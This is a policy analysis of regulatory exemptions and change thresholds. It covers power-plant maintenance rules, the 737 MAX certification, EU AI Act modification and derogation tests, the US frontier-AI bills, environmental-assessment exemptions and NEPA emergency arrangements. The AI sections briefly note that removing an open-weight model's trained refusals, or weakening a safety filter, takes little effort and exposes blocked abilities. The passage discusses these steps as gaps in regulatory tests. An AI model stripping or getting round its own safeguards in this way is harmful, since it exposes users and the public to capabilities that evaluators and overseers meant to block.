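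A rule that ends an exemption only after a large change can miss gradual change. An owner who makes a hundred small alterations, none large enough to count, ends up with a new system that nobody has reviewed. A stricter rule would catch more of these alterations, but owners would put off improvements, including safety improvements, that might trigger an expensive review.

### Routine maintenance at power plants

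American clean-air law has had both problems. A plant loses its exempt status when it undergoes a major modification that increases emissions, but EPA's regulations excuse "routine maintenance, repair and replacement" without defining the phrase.

In the 1980s, Wisconsin Electric planned to spend $87.5 million replacing steam drums and other major parts at its Port Washington plant, whose five coal units dated from 1935 to 1950, so that the plant could run until 2010. The company called the work routine. EPA weighed the work's nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost and disagreed, and a federal appeals court upheld that conclusion in 1990. Weighing these five factors gives sensible answers in extreme cases like this one, but the owner of a plant that needs a medium-sized repair cannot predict the result.

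In 2003 EPA tried to set a fixed cost limit. The rule would have let owners replace parts with equivalent ones and keep their exemption, as long as the work cost no more than 20 percent of the price of a new unit and the basic design stayed the same. Five projects at the limit would have cost as much as a new unit. A federal appeals court blocked the rule before it took effect and struck it down in 2006, because the statute refers to "any physical change" that increases emissions.

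Duke Energy and the government disagreed about how to measure an increase in emissions. Between 1988 and 2000 the company replaced or redesigned 29 sets of boiler tubes, partly so that its units could run longer each day. Longer running times could raise yearly emissions even if hourly emissions stayed the same. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that only the hourly rate mattered. AI regulators will face a similar choice, since an update that makes a model cheaper to run can greatly increase the number of requests without changing the risk of each one.

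The amount of good work the rule prevented is harder to estimate. EPA told the President in 2002 that owners had cancelled projects that would have made plants safer and more efficient, but GAO noted a year later that EPA had relied on anecdotes from industry. The drop in investment that Bushnell and Wolfram found during the enforcement drive is better evidence that owners avoided some work, but nobody has shown that the air was dirtier as a result.

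### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have to make the same judgement when a manufacturer redesigns an approved aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the first 737 in 1967. Boeing presented the 737 MAX as a changed version of that aircraft, not as a new type, and the FAA approved the first MAX in March 2017. Two MAX aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

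Under FAA rules, a significantly changed aircraft must generally meet current safety standards. Older standards can still apply to areas the change does not affect, and to areas where meeting the current ones would be impractical or add little to safety. The Boeing 737 MAX therefore had new engines but an older style of cockpit alert system, which did not fully meet a standard from 2010. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that Boeing had estimated that full compliance would cost more than $10 billion, and that the FAA had granted an exception.

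The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. During development the company gave MCAS much more control over the tail and extended it to low-speed flight, where a reading from a single sensor could trigger it. In both crashes, false readings made the software push the nose down repeatedly.

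The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that the documents submitted to the FAA had not evaluated MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had also failed to update some of them as the software changed. The panel recommended that regulators judge every change by its effect on the whole aircraft.

According to meeting minutes described in the House transportation committee's September 2020 report, Boeing staff warned in 2013 that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. They proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Any rule on changes gives owners a similar incentive to play down a change if they are the ones who describe it.

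Reviewing the MAX as a new type might not have prevented the crashes. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that such a review would not necessarily have produced a safer aircraft. That is plausible, because the FAA delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees and did not fully understand the final version of MCAS, and both could have happened with a new type. But approval as a changed version gave Boeing a reason to play down the differences from earlier 737s.

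In December 2020 Congress barred the FAA from approving airliners without a modern crew-alerting system, starting two years later. Two more variants, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, were still awaiting approval as the deadline approached. Boeing argued that pilots who move between variants are safer if the cockpits match, while relatives of people killed in the crashes opposed an extension. In December 2022 Congress exempted any aircraft whose manufacturer had applied for approval before the 2020 law.

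This exemption applied the filing-date test for projects in progress, but added a condition. Boeing had to develop an additional check on the angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. MAX aircraft already in service must have both within three years of the MAX 10's approval. Congress used the exemption for two unfinished variants to get a safety improvement for the whole fleet, which it could not have got by enforcing the deadline alone.

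### The EU test for older high-risk systems

Under the amended Article 111 of the European Union's AI Act, older high-risk systems sold to private users stay exempt until there are "significant changes in their designs", a phrase the Act does not define. Under Recital 39, the exemption lasts while the design is unchanged and ends after a significant change, but the recital does not address small changes. The article should prevail, so a small change would not end the exemption.

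The Act does define a similar term, "substantial modification", for high-risk systems that have passed a conformity assessment, the check required before sale. CERRE, a European think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains the definition in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose the provider assessed. The Act's own explanation, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. A substantially modified system counts as new and needs another assessment.

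This definition is hard to apply to legacy systems because they have no original assessment to compare them with. Applying the two phrases can also lead to different results. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer starts using a tool for ranking job applicants to evaluate existing staff for promotion as well, and adds company data and video analysis. That is probably a substantial modification. If the retailer used an unaltered legacy tool for promotions, the purpose would change but arguably not the design, so the tool might remain exempt.

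Three of the paper's other variations are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the tool each year on the latest twelve months of applications, the retailer might change the weight the tool gives to different qualifications, or the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model in an update. Replacing the model looks like a significant change in design, because the tool relies mostly on that model. One round of retraining on similar data doesn't look like a significant change, but five rounds might produce a tool that ranks people quite differently. A regulator would notice this only by comparing the tool with its version on the cut-off date, rather than with last year's version.

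Even that comparison would miss some changes in risk, because AI systems often depend on one another. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and others use the score to advise on anaesthetic doses and to decide when to alert staff on the ward. The vendor of the first system recalibrates it, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system now receives scores that mean something different from the ones its developer tested it on, and may miss patients who are getting worse. Nobody has substantially modified any of the systems, and reviewing each one separately would find nothing wrong, as in the MCAS review, so the hospital would have to test the whole chain.

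Under the Act, a provider can describe future changes to a system in its original assessment, including the ways it may continue to learn, and then make those changes without a new assessment. This is a good way to avoid discouraging improvements to assessed systems. Providers will want to describe the changes as broadly as possible, so the assessor has to insist on limits, such as a minimum accuracy for each group of applicants. Legislators could offer the same arrangement to owners of legacy systems who submit a plan and baseline test results.

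### One third of the original training compute

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a firm that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

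Suppose a firm modifies a model that another developer trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. The threshold for the modification is 10^25 operations, so the firm becomes a provider with its own duties if it uses 1.2 × 10^25, but not if it uses 8 × 10^24.

If the firm cannot find out or estimate how much computation the developer used, the guidelines set the threshold for a model with systemic risk at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The modification of 8 × 10^24 would then count. A developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore create legal duties for its customers. Published figures are also inexact, because the European Commission accepts estimates with a 30 percent margin of error. In this example, the threshold could be anywhere from 7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25.

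The guidelines do not specify whether to add together the computation used in successive modifications. Suppose four firms modify the model in turn, each using 9 × 10^24 operations. Their total of 3.6 × 10^25 exceeds the original training, but no firm individually crosses the threshold. If the second firm treats the first firm's version as its original, the starting figure becomes 3.9 × 10^25 and the threshold rises to 1.3 × 10^25.

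None of this applies to the original developer, whose later versions all count as the same model. But if the model has systemic risk, the developer must reassess it at regular intervals and before important decisions. When a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers, it may be unclear which of them is the modifier, so the European Commission considers who controls the parameters.

A firm whose changes exceed the threshold has lighter duties than the original developer. According to the European Commission's FAQ, it must document only its own changes and new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the modified version is presumed under the guidelines to have it too, and the firm must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

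Lawyers disagreed about whether modified versions of legacy models should get the same extra time to comply as the originals. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), published about two weeks before the final guidelines, argued that they all should. The firm wrote that it would be absurd to regulate a minor adjustment while the original model had two more years to comply, and that a modifier could hardly explain its changes to an architecture that nobody had documented. According to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), however, under the final guidelines a third party that significantly changes a legacy model after 2 August 2025 appears to be subject to the rules for that modification.

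The high threshold addresses the complaint about minor adjustments. The lack of documents is a real difficulty, but a firm can still describe its own training data and test the finished model. Giving the extra time to firms that build on old models would also have let any firm avoid the rules until August 2027 by using one.

The one-third test is weak because computation is a poor measure of danger. Removing the trained refusals from an open-weight model takes a tiny fraction of the threshold amount. The guidelines also leave out some computation that can matter a great deal, such as the training of a larger model whose outputs the modifier uses to teach the smaller one. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and says it may change its approach.

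The Commission's Joint Research Centre has examined the alternative of measuring how much a model's behaviour has changed. Evaluators could compare the two versions' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions. This would detect a dangerous modification that used little computing power, although someone would have to test both versions and decide how much difference matters. A regulator could use the computing threshold to identify obvious cases and require behavioural tests for modifications below it that affect dangerous abilities or safeguards.

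### California and the FRONTIER Act

*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) requires a transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model but does not define the term. Each large developer sets its own test for what counts as substantial and must explain it in its published safety framework. A large developer that ignores its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. Frontier developers with $500 million or less in revenue must also report substantial modifications but do not have to publish a test.

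The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the US House of Representatives, by contrast defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is *deployed* that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are letting users fine-tune the model, releasing its parameters and adding a feature. The definition is partly circular, since a developer must decide whether a change calls for an assessment before it can know whether the law requires a report on it. The Department of Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to set clearer criteria.

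The bill also counts later training towards the frontier-model threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model becomes a frontier model and its developer must publish a report before or when it deploys the new version. California counts later training in the same way. Under the EU guidelines, another firm could give this model the same additional training without becoming its provider, because 2 × 10^25 is less than a third of the original 9 × 10^25.

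Counting all of a model's training toward the threshold prevents a developer from staying below it by training in stages, but this doesn't help once the model has passed 10^26. If a developer then doubles the model's training and offers it to the public in the same way as before, the model may be far more capable. Read literally, the bill might not treat this as a substantial modification. Another clause suggests that it would, because it lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside "other substantial modification". The Department of Commerce should settle this by including large gains in capability in its criteria.

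A cumulative total can also cover people the law was not meant for. Suppose a small firm downloads an open-weight model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning it for legal work. The combined training compute exceeds the threshold, so the bill could make the firm a frontier developer. The firm would have a better defence in California, where the definition refers to the computing power that a person "has used, or intends to use". The EU's relative test avoids this problem.

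### Five hard cases

The table applies three of these tests to common changes, assuming nothing else about the system changes. No court has ruled on these questions, so the entries are predictions based on the wording. In California, the result depends on what each large developer has written in its framework.

| Change | EU one-third line for third parties | EU test for legacy high-risk systems | FRONTIER Act |
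|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Not crossed | Counts only if the system does something significantly different | Probably does not count |
| Access to tools | Not crossed | Probably counts | Probably counts as a new feature |
| Weakened safety filter | Not crossed | Arguable | Arguable |
| Release of the weights | Not crossed | Probably does not count | Counts if a risk assessment is necessary |
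| Safety fix | Crossed only by very heavy retraining | Counts if the design changes enough | Probably does not count |

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a product gives its model before the user types anything. Developers edit these instructions constantly, and most edits only affect things like tone. But some prompts unlock new capabilities, and CERRE lists these among the changes that can alter a system's risk. Reviewing every edit would be pointless, so whether an edit ends the exemption has to depend on what the new prompt enables.

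Changes to a system's tools are easier to judge. A chatbot that can only write text becomes a different kind of product when it can run code, send emails or make payments, even though its parameters are the same. Regulators could list the tools that always trigger a re-review. The paper recommends lists of changes that do and do not trigger one, like those the EU already has for software in medical devices.

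An engineer can weaken a safety filter in minutes, without retraining the model, and expose abilities that the filter had been blocking. If evaluators tested the model with its safeguards removed, as CAISI often does, the regulator already knows about those abilities. If they tested only the finished product, their results won't cover what users can do after the change, and the developer should need a new assessment before making it.

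Releasing the weights does not change the model itself, so tests based on design or computation do not detect it. It is still the most serious of the five changes, because anyone can then remove the safeguards and the developer cannot reverse the release. The FRONTIER Act rightly names it, while the EU's guidelines cover it less directly, through the duty to reassess models with systemic risk before important decisions.

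A safety fix should not end a system's exempt status if that would lead owners to leave known flaws in place. But a regulator should check any change labeled a safety fix, because a fix can create new risks, as MCAS did when Boeing added it to correct the way the 737 MAX handled. Retraining a model to refuse one kind of request can also change how it responds to others. The owner could make an urgent fix immediately, notify the regulator and submit test results within a few weeks. The exemption would continue if the tests showed no new risks, which is close to the approach in the European Commission's draft guidance on software updates under the EU's cybersecurity law. The tests need not cover the whole system. CERRE points out that the EU's general guide to product rules does not require manufacturers to retest aspects of a product that a modification does not affect.

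## Exemptions in exceptional cases under environmental law

The most developed provision for special-case exemptions is Article 2(4) of the EU directive on environmental impact assessment, which lets national governments exempt a project "in exceptional cases". The original 1985 directive contained a version of this provision, and a 2014 amendment made it harder to use. The European Commission's *Guidance document regarding application of exemptions under the Environmental Impact Assessment Directive* (2019) explains how the Commission interprets each condition for an exemption, though only the Court of Justice can settle what the directive means.

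### The conditions of Article 2(4)

The directive does not define an exceptional case. The Commission reads the phrase narrowly because the Court has read the directive's other exceptions that way. Most of the exceptional cases that governments notified between 2014 and 2017 were civil emergencies, which a separate rule now covers. The three others were a project to secure a gas supply, one that served a strategic interest in renewable energy, and one that carried out political commitments made during reconciliation talks between communities. According to the Commission, failing to proceed would have threatened political, administrative or economic stability in each case. Since political commitments were accepted as grounds, the phrase may be broader in practice than it sounds. But the amendment to the directive applied only from May 2017, and governments probably took most of these decisions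 under the older, looser wording.

The exemption must also be for a specific project. A government cannot exempt all gas terminals or flood barriers as a class, and must make and defend a separate decision for each project.

Since the amendment, the government must show that applying the directive would harm the project's purpose. Suppose a country's only gas pipeline is wearing out. If engineers need a year to design a replacement, the assessment can be done during that time, and the government cannot use the exemption, however exceptional the situation is. If the replacement has to be running within two months, the government probably can use it. A government could try to get around this condition by writing a deadline into the project's purpose, such as having a pipeline by March. A court would then have to ask whether anything serious depended on that date.

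The amendment also requires governments to meet the directive's objectives even when they use the exemption. This seems contradictory, because the main objective is to assess a project's effects before consent, and the exemption lets governments skip that assessment. The Commission says a government serves the objective as far as it can by following the remaining steps. The Court took a similar view in 2019, when it held that these steps are more than formalities.

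One step is to consider another form of assessment. For instance, a survey for protected species can take a year. If work has to start sooner, the developer can still report on everything else. A government that urgently needs somewhere to put hazardous waste may not have time to study every possible landfill site fully, but it can check the risk to groundwater at each. If only the first stage of a project is urgent, the later stages can go through the full procedure. The government only has to consider these options, though, and may conclude that none is suitable.

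The government must then publish its reasons and send them to the Commission before it grants consent. The Commission passes them on to the other member states, but Article 2(4) does not require anyone's approval. Even with an exemption, the government must consult any other EU country that the project is likely to affect significantly, and the separate EU laws on habitats and water continue to apply.

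Member states can choose whether to put this exemption into national law. One Northern Irish regulation, as originally made, let a government department exempt a project in an exceptional case, after considering another form of assessment. The department did not need anyone else's consent, but it had to advertise the decision generally and locally, describe the project and give its reasons. It could not exempt a project that seemed likely to have significant effects on another country in the European Economic Area. This rule was stricter than the directive, which only preserves that country's right to consultation, and it matters because Northern Ireland shares a land border with the Republic of Ireland.

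### Defence, civil emergencies and acts of parliament

The directive has two other exemptions for individual projects, and the 2014 amendment changed both.

| Provision | What the government may skip | Main condition | Notice to the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1(3) | The whole directive | The project's only purpose is defence or the response to a civil emergency | None |
| Article 2(4) | The usual assessment, but not consultation of affected neighbouring countries | The case is exceptional, and applying the directive would harm the project's purpose | Before consent |
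| Article 2(5) | Public consultation at home | A specific act of the legislature approves the project in detail | Every two years |

Article 1(3) is the most powerful of these because it takes a project outside the directive altogether, but its test of purpose is strict. The amendment added the word "sole", so an airfield that serves both the air force and charter flights, like the one near Bolzano, stays within the directive. The wording still allows a government to exempt a purely military part of a larger project.

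Before the amendment, governments had to use Article 2(4) for civil emergencies, which meant notifying the Commission and considering another form of assessment. The amendment removed both requirements for emergencies while tightening the rules for everything else. The Commission tries to limit the effect by distinguishing projects that respond to an emergency from those that prevent one. Urgent rebuilding after an earthquake can qualify for the exemption, but a flood barrier in a town that has already flooded several times probably cannot, because the government could have built it earlier.

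Article 2(5) covers projects that a legislature approves directly. These used to fall outside the directive entirely. Now the government can skip only the public consultation, on the theory that parliamentary debate serves the same purpose. It must still assess the project's effects and consult the environmental authorities. To qualify, the legislative act must give the developer the right to start without further permission, and the legislators must have had the information that an ordinary assessment would have given officials. A vote that merely ratifies a decision officials have already made does not qualify. National courts must be able to review the act and set it aside.

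### Ten more years at Doel

The leading case on Article 2(4) concerns two nuclear reactors at Doel, on the river Scheldt near Antwerp and the Dutch border. In 2003 Belgium passed a law to close its seven reactors between 2015 and 2025, each after 40 years of operation. The law let the government depart from this timetable if the electricity supply was at risk. This was a real concern because nuclear plants produced more than half of the country's electricity, according to *Case C-411/17, Inter-Environnement Wallonie and Bond Beter Leefmilieu Vlaanderen*, a presentation by Lavrysen, a president of Belgium's Constitutional Court.

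Doel 1 stopped in February 2015, and Doel 2 was due to stop later that year. In June, the Belgian parliament authorised Doel 1 to produce electricity again until February 2025 and extended the life of Doel 2 until December 2025. The operator, Electrabel, had to invest about €700 million, largely in safety. World Nuclear News' *EU court rules on extended operation of Doel units* reports that the nuclear regulator required Electrabel to complete all priority measures before long-term operation could begin. But nobody carried out an environmental assessment. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's (2018) summary of an earlier stage of the case, this was because a preliminary examination had found that the works did not need one.

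Two environmental groups asked the Constitutional Court to annul the law, and the judges referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In its *Judgment in Case C-411/17* (2019), the Court of Justice held that the extension and the works were a single project, although the law did not mention the works. It found the environmental risk of running the reactors for ten more years comparable to that of first starting them up. Belgium should therefore have assessed the project, and consulted the Netherlands, before passing the law.

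Belgium could have avoided the assessment under Article 2(4) only by showing that a threat to the electricity supply was reasonably likely and that the project was urgent enough to justify skipping the assessment. A general wish for secure electricity is not enough. Urgency would have been hard to argue, because the closing dates had been in Belgian law for twelve years. The Court left the facts to the Belgian judges, but noted that Belgium did not appear to have followed the steps that the exemption requires. Even with a valid exemption, Belgium would still have had to consult the Netherlands.

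The EU's habitats law sets a further test, which matters at Doel because several protected sites are nearby. If an assessment finds that a project would damage a protected site and there is no alternative, the need for a secure electricity supply can still justify the project. If the site contains a priority habitat or species, only a genuine and serious threat of interruption to the supply can justify it.

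Annulling the law immediately could have taken both reactors out of service. The Court therefore allowed national judges to keep such a law in force exceptionally, if their own legal system permits it. They can do so only if the electricity supply faces a genuine and serious threat of interruption that the country cannot avert by other means, such as buying electricity from its neighbours, and only for the time needed to correct the breach. *Fear of the Dark*, a journal article on the case, describes this as adding electricity shortages to the reasons that can justify regularising a project afterwards. In March 2020 the Constitutional Court annulled the law but maintained its effects until the end of 2022 at the latest.

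Keeping an unlawful project going is therefore harder than getting an exemption in advance, which requires only a reasonably likely risk. This gives governments a reason to use the exemption openly instead of ignoring the directive and asking for leniency later. But the incentive is weak when the courts are slow. Nearly five years passed between the Belgian law and its annulment, and by the end of 2022 Doel 1 had used up almost eight of its ten extra years.

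### Emergency arrangements in the United States

American agencies have handled emergencies through a regulation under the National Environmental Policy Act. The Energy Department's *Special Environmental Analyses* quotes the version in force from July 2024. An agency that must act before it can complete an environmental impact statement consults the Council on Environmental Quality about "alternative arrangements". These may cover only what is necessary to control the emergency's immediate impacts, and the agency must still comply with the statute, though in a different way. In this respect the American rule is stricter than Article 2(4), which lets a government skip assessment entirely if it concludes that no other assessment is suitable.

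The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its regulations in 2025 but kept the practice of allowing special arrangements in emergencies. Its *Emergencies and the National Environmental Policy Act Guidance* (2026) repeats that these arrangements do not waive the Act. Its examples of emergencies include wildfires, disease outbreaks, economic crises and "emergencies declared by the President".

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Alternative Arrangements for Emergency Actions with Significant Effects* (2025) lists cases since 1980, most of which involve what most people would call emergencies. The Army sprayed against mosquitoes during an encephalitis outbreak in Arizona, the wildlife service captured the last six wild California condors to save the species, and the park service built an escape route in Hawaii before lava covered the existing roads. But in the first case, the Council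 let Detroit begin buying and clearing land for a car factory after General Motors threatened to build the plant outside the city unless a site was cleared by May 1981. A federal court upheld the arrangement, so a broad reading of "emergency" is not new.

### Sonar training off California

The best-known dispute over the word concerned the US Navy. In February 2007 it was planning 14 training exercises off southern California through January 2009, using powerful sonar that can find quiet diesel-electric submarines. The Navy concluded from a short assessment that the exercises would not significantly affect the environment, and did not prepare a full impact statement. According to the Ninth Circuit's *NRDC v. Winter* (2008), the Navy itself estimated that the exercises would cause 564 physical injuries to marine mammals, nearly all of them beaked whales, and about 170,000 cases of disturbed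 behaviour. The Navy did not know how much sound harms a beaked whale, so it was deliberately cautious and counted every exposure above a low threshold as an injury.

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, and several others sued. A district court let the exercises continue but ordered the Navy to turn off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, instead of the 200 yards in the Navy's own precautions, and to reduce the sonar's power in certain sea conditions. The Navy then went to the Council on Environmental Quality. Within five days, in January 2008, the Council found "emergency circumstances" and allowed training to continue under the Navy's own precautions.

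The lower courts did not accept this. *When a Loss Is Almost a Victory*, an article on the case, explains that they took an emergency to be something unforeseen, whereas the Navy's difficulty came from its own inadequate compliance. A regulation in the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Emergencies* also excludes "a failure to plan for a project", and the European Commission takes a similar view of towns that flood repeatedly. In its brief, *Winter v. NRDC*, the Justice Department argued that the President had found the training essential to national security and that the restrictions put the preparation of naval forces at risk.

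In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court lifted the two disputed restrictions. The majority held that the need for realistic training plainly outweighed the plaintiffs' interests. It noted the Navy's point that 40 years of sonar training in those waters had produced no documented injury to a marine mammal. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because naval lookouts would detect only one beaked whale in 50, according to an estimate the Ninth Circuit had cited.

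The Supreme Court did not decide whether the Council could lawfully treat the Navy's situation as an emergency. NRDC had largely stopped defending the lower courts' definition of the term and challenged the Council's authority to grant such relief. The limits of "emergency" were therefore unsettled when a later administration applied the term to energy.

### Energy permits in 28 days

President Trump declared a national energy emergency on taking office in January 2025. In April, the Interior Department's *Alternative Arrangements for NEPA Compliance* (2025) created a fast review procedure for companies seeking permission to produce, transport or refine energy. Once a company requests it in writing, officials should finish a short assessment in about 14 days or a full impact statement in about 28 days, compared with the ordinary limits of one year and two years. Officials don't have to seek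 public comment on an assessment. For an impact statement, they usually accept comments for about ten days and hold one public meeting, but they don't publish a draft for comment. Only a few senior officials can approve a project this way, and they must record how it addresses the emergency. The Interior Department's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) confirms that projects already under review can switch to this procedure.

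Kranz (2026), in *One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court*, describes the first uses. The department approved the reopening and expansion of the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah 11 days after announcing it would use the fast procedure. Officials gave local tribes a week to comment and the public no opportunity. The department also let an oil-loading facility in Utah expand from 20,000 to 100,000 barrels a day, and it prepared a full impact statement in 28 days for a Wyoming coal mine that will extract more than 9 million tons of federal coal.

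Kranz argues that this differs from earlier practice because people disagree about whether there is an emergency and because many of the projects will deliver energy only well into the future. The declaration also leaves out wind and solar power, which is an odd choice for a country short of electricity. The Velvet-Wood mine supports the point about timing. It had been inactive for decades, and construction began only in November 2025, more than five months after the approval, so a month of public comment might have delayed it very little.

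Other agencies also acted on the declaration. Baker Botts' *Army Corps Seeks to Fast Track 600 Energy and Infrastructure Projects* reports that the US Army Corps of Engineers identified more than 600 projects for possible emergency treatment, which it had previously used for threats to human life. The Corps quickly took the list down to allow more time to vet the projects, according to a Reuters report carried by Oil & Gas 360.

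Most of this would fail the European test. Interior's arrangement covers a whole class of projects, while Article 2(4) requires a separate justification for each. Officials must record how a project addresses the emergency, which comes closest to that justification. But they start from the premise that an emergency exists, whereas Belgium would have had to show that its electricity supply was probably at risk and that these two reactors could not wait for an assessment.

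### Rare use and routine use

Defenders of emergency powers argue that no legislature can foresee every case in which waiting does more harm than going ahead. If an agency had been required to spend two years on an impact statement before capturing the condors, there might have been none left. If the law allows no exemption, officials may break it, and they will then publish no reasons and consider no substitute for the missing assessment. This is a good argument for having the power, but it depends on how long the review takes. A year-long wildlife survey may be impossible in a crisis, but tests of an AI model are much quicker, so urgency would less often justify skipping them.

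Supporters of the 2025 procedures also say that ordinary reviews are needlessly slow. In *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint* (Soraghan, 2026), Alex Herrgott, who led a federal permitting council in the first Trump administration, complains that before the official review began, companies used to spend months on studies that no law required. He may well be right, but the remedy is a better ordinary procedure, which would help wind farms as much as coal mines.

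For most of the American rule's history, the Council's list does not support the opposing argument that exceptional powers become routine because each use makes the next one easier to justify. The list contains 16 arrangements from the 1980s, 16 from the 1990s, nine from the 2000s and six from the 2010s, then none until April 2025. Some covered many projects, as in the rebuilding of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, but these were tied to a particular place or event. The list leaves out emergency actions without significant effects.

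Three more arrangements, for the Interior, Agriculture and Energy departments, followed in less than four months of 2025. The last, which appears in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Emergencies and NEPA*, brought the total to 50. All three apply to classes of energy projects across the country, so the number of arrangements no longer shows how often agencies use them. Soraghan reports that a lawsuit filed in December 2025 listed nine mining, oil and gas projects that Interior had reviewed without public comment. Ted Boling, a former Council official, told Soraghan that the government had not released enough data to show whether permitting overall was faster.

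The energy emergency could also last a long time. Kranz explains that a declared emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it, and in practice Congress needs a veto-proof majority to end one early. In June 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) listed the 28-day procedure among its general improvements to permitting, which suggests that the administration sees it as more than a temporary measure. The courts may still limit the procedure. Columbia Law School's *Interior Clears a Path for Fossil Fuel Development without Environmental Review* (2025) predicted that opponents would challenge individual approvals as arbitrary.

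Governments used Article 2(4) three times in four years outside civil emergencies, which suggests that the European exemption had not become routine by 2017. The Commission's figures cannot show whether exemptions for civil emergencies have become routine since then, because governments that rely on Article 1(3) no longer have to report doing so.

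## Waivers and derogations in AI rules

Article 46 of the EU AI Act lets a national authority, in exceptional cases, allow a high-risk AI system into use before it has passed its conformity assessment. Lawyers call this kind of permission a derogation. These assessments do not become mandatory until December 2027, so nobody has needed a derogation yet. American federal agencies have already been excusing their own AI systems from safeguards since 2024, and their published figures give some idea of how officials use such powers.

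### Article 46, step by step

Suppose a region floods in 2029 and its rescue service wants to use new software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, a high-risk use under the Act. The provider has not finished the conformity assessment.

Someone must first submit a justified request to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale. *Article 46 Derogation from conformity assessment procedure* lets the authority allow a specific system for exceptional reasons of public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. Long queues at the certification bodies are not a listed reason. A flood clearly qualifies. The industrial ground is looser, and a government might try to use it for a struggling steelworks.

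Under the later paragraphs of Article 46, as the EU adopted it in 2024, the authority may give permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The provider can therefore skip the assessment procedure, but the system must still meet the requirements. This seems circular, because the assessment is meant to establish whether the system meets them. In practice the authority would have to rely on whatever tests and documents the provider already had. For many systems the derogation would even add scrutiny, since providers usually carry out the ordinary assessment themselves.

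The permission is valid only in that country, and only for a limited period while the provider completes the assessment, which it must do without undue delay. The Act sets no maximum length for this period, but the rule is still stricter than the exemption for exceptional cases in environmental law, which can excuse a project from assessment permanently.

The authority must then inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If none of them does, the permission stands. If a member state objects, or the Commission thinks the permission is unlawful or the finding of compliance unfounded, the Commission consults the country and the companies involved and decides whether the permission is justified. If it isn't, the national authority must withdraw it. Nothing in the article suspends the permission in the meantime, so a short emergency could be over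 before the Commission decides.

Under the article, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system and request permission during or after the use if there is an urgent and exceptional public security reason, or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to somebody's life or physical safety. The European Commission's *Recital 130* page describes this as a power for "duly justified situations". If the authority reviewing the request refuses, the police must stop immediately and discard all the results. An investigator may then lose needed evidence, but discarding the results cannot undo a search or an arrest. The reviewing authority also need not share sensitive police data with the Commission or other states, which could leave them with little basis for an objection, and the Act keeps police systems in a non-public part of the EU register.

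Article 46 does not cover AI in products such as medical devices, which have derogations in their own laws. It does not apply to general-purpose models either, because the Act requires no conformity assessment for them.

### Military and national security uses

Article 2(3), by contrast, excludes from the Act any AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows. Any type of organisation can rely on the exclusion, whether it is an army or a private contractor. No official has to decide that a particular system qualifies, give reasons, set an end date or tell the Commission.

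The main limit on the exemption is the word "exclusively". A face-recognition system that an intelligence service uses only to track foreign agents is outside the Act, but if the police also use it to find burglars, that use falls within the Act. Environmental law has a similar test for projects whose only purpose is defence, but the AI test is harder to enforce because neighbours can see who uses an airfield, while outsiders usually cannot see who uses software.

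The American rules for federal agencies also exclude AI that is part of a "national security system", a category defined by statute. In late 2023, public commenters on the draft rules objected that an agency could use a trivial security purpose to exempt AI used in policing or immigration. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, replied in its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) that the law limits the grounds for the designation and that an executive order required the exclusion. It added that these systems have their own security rules. The systems are therefore not unregulated, but cybersecurity controls do not test whether a system treats people fairly.

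Governments have good reasons to keep military systems away from a civilian product regulator, but those reasons are a better argument for a separate, confidential review than for having no decision on record.

### The rules for American agencies

In March 2024, OMB issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a memorandum usually known by its number, M-24-10. It gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum safeguards to AI that affected people's rights or safety. Agencies had to assess the AI's impact, test it in realistic conditions, have it independently evaluated and monitor it afterwards. If a system lacked these safeguards after the deadline, the agency had to stop using it until it complied. The rule applied to existing systems as well as new ones.

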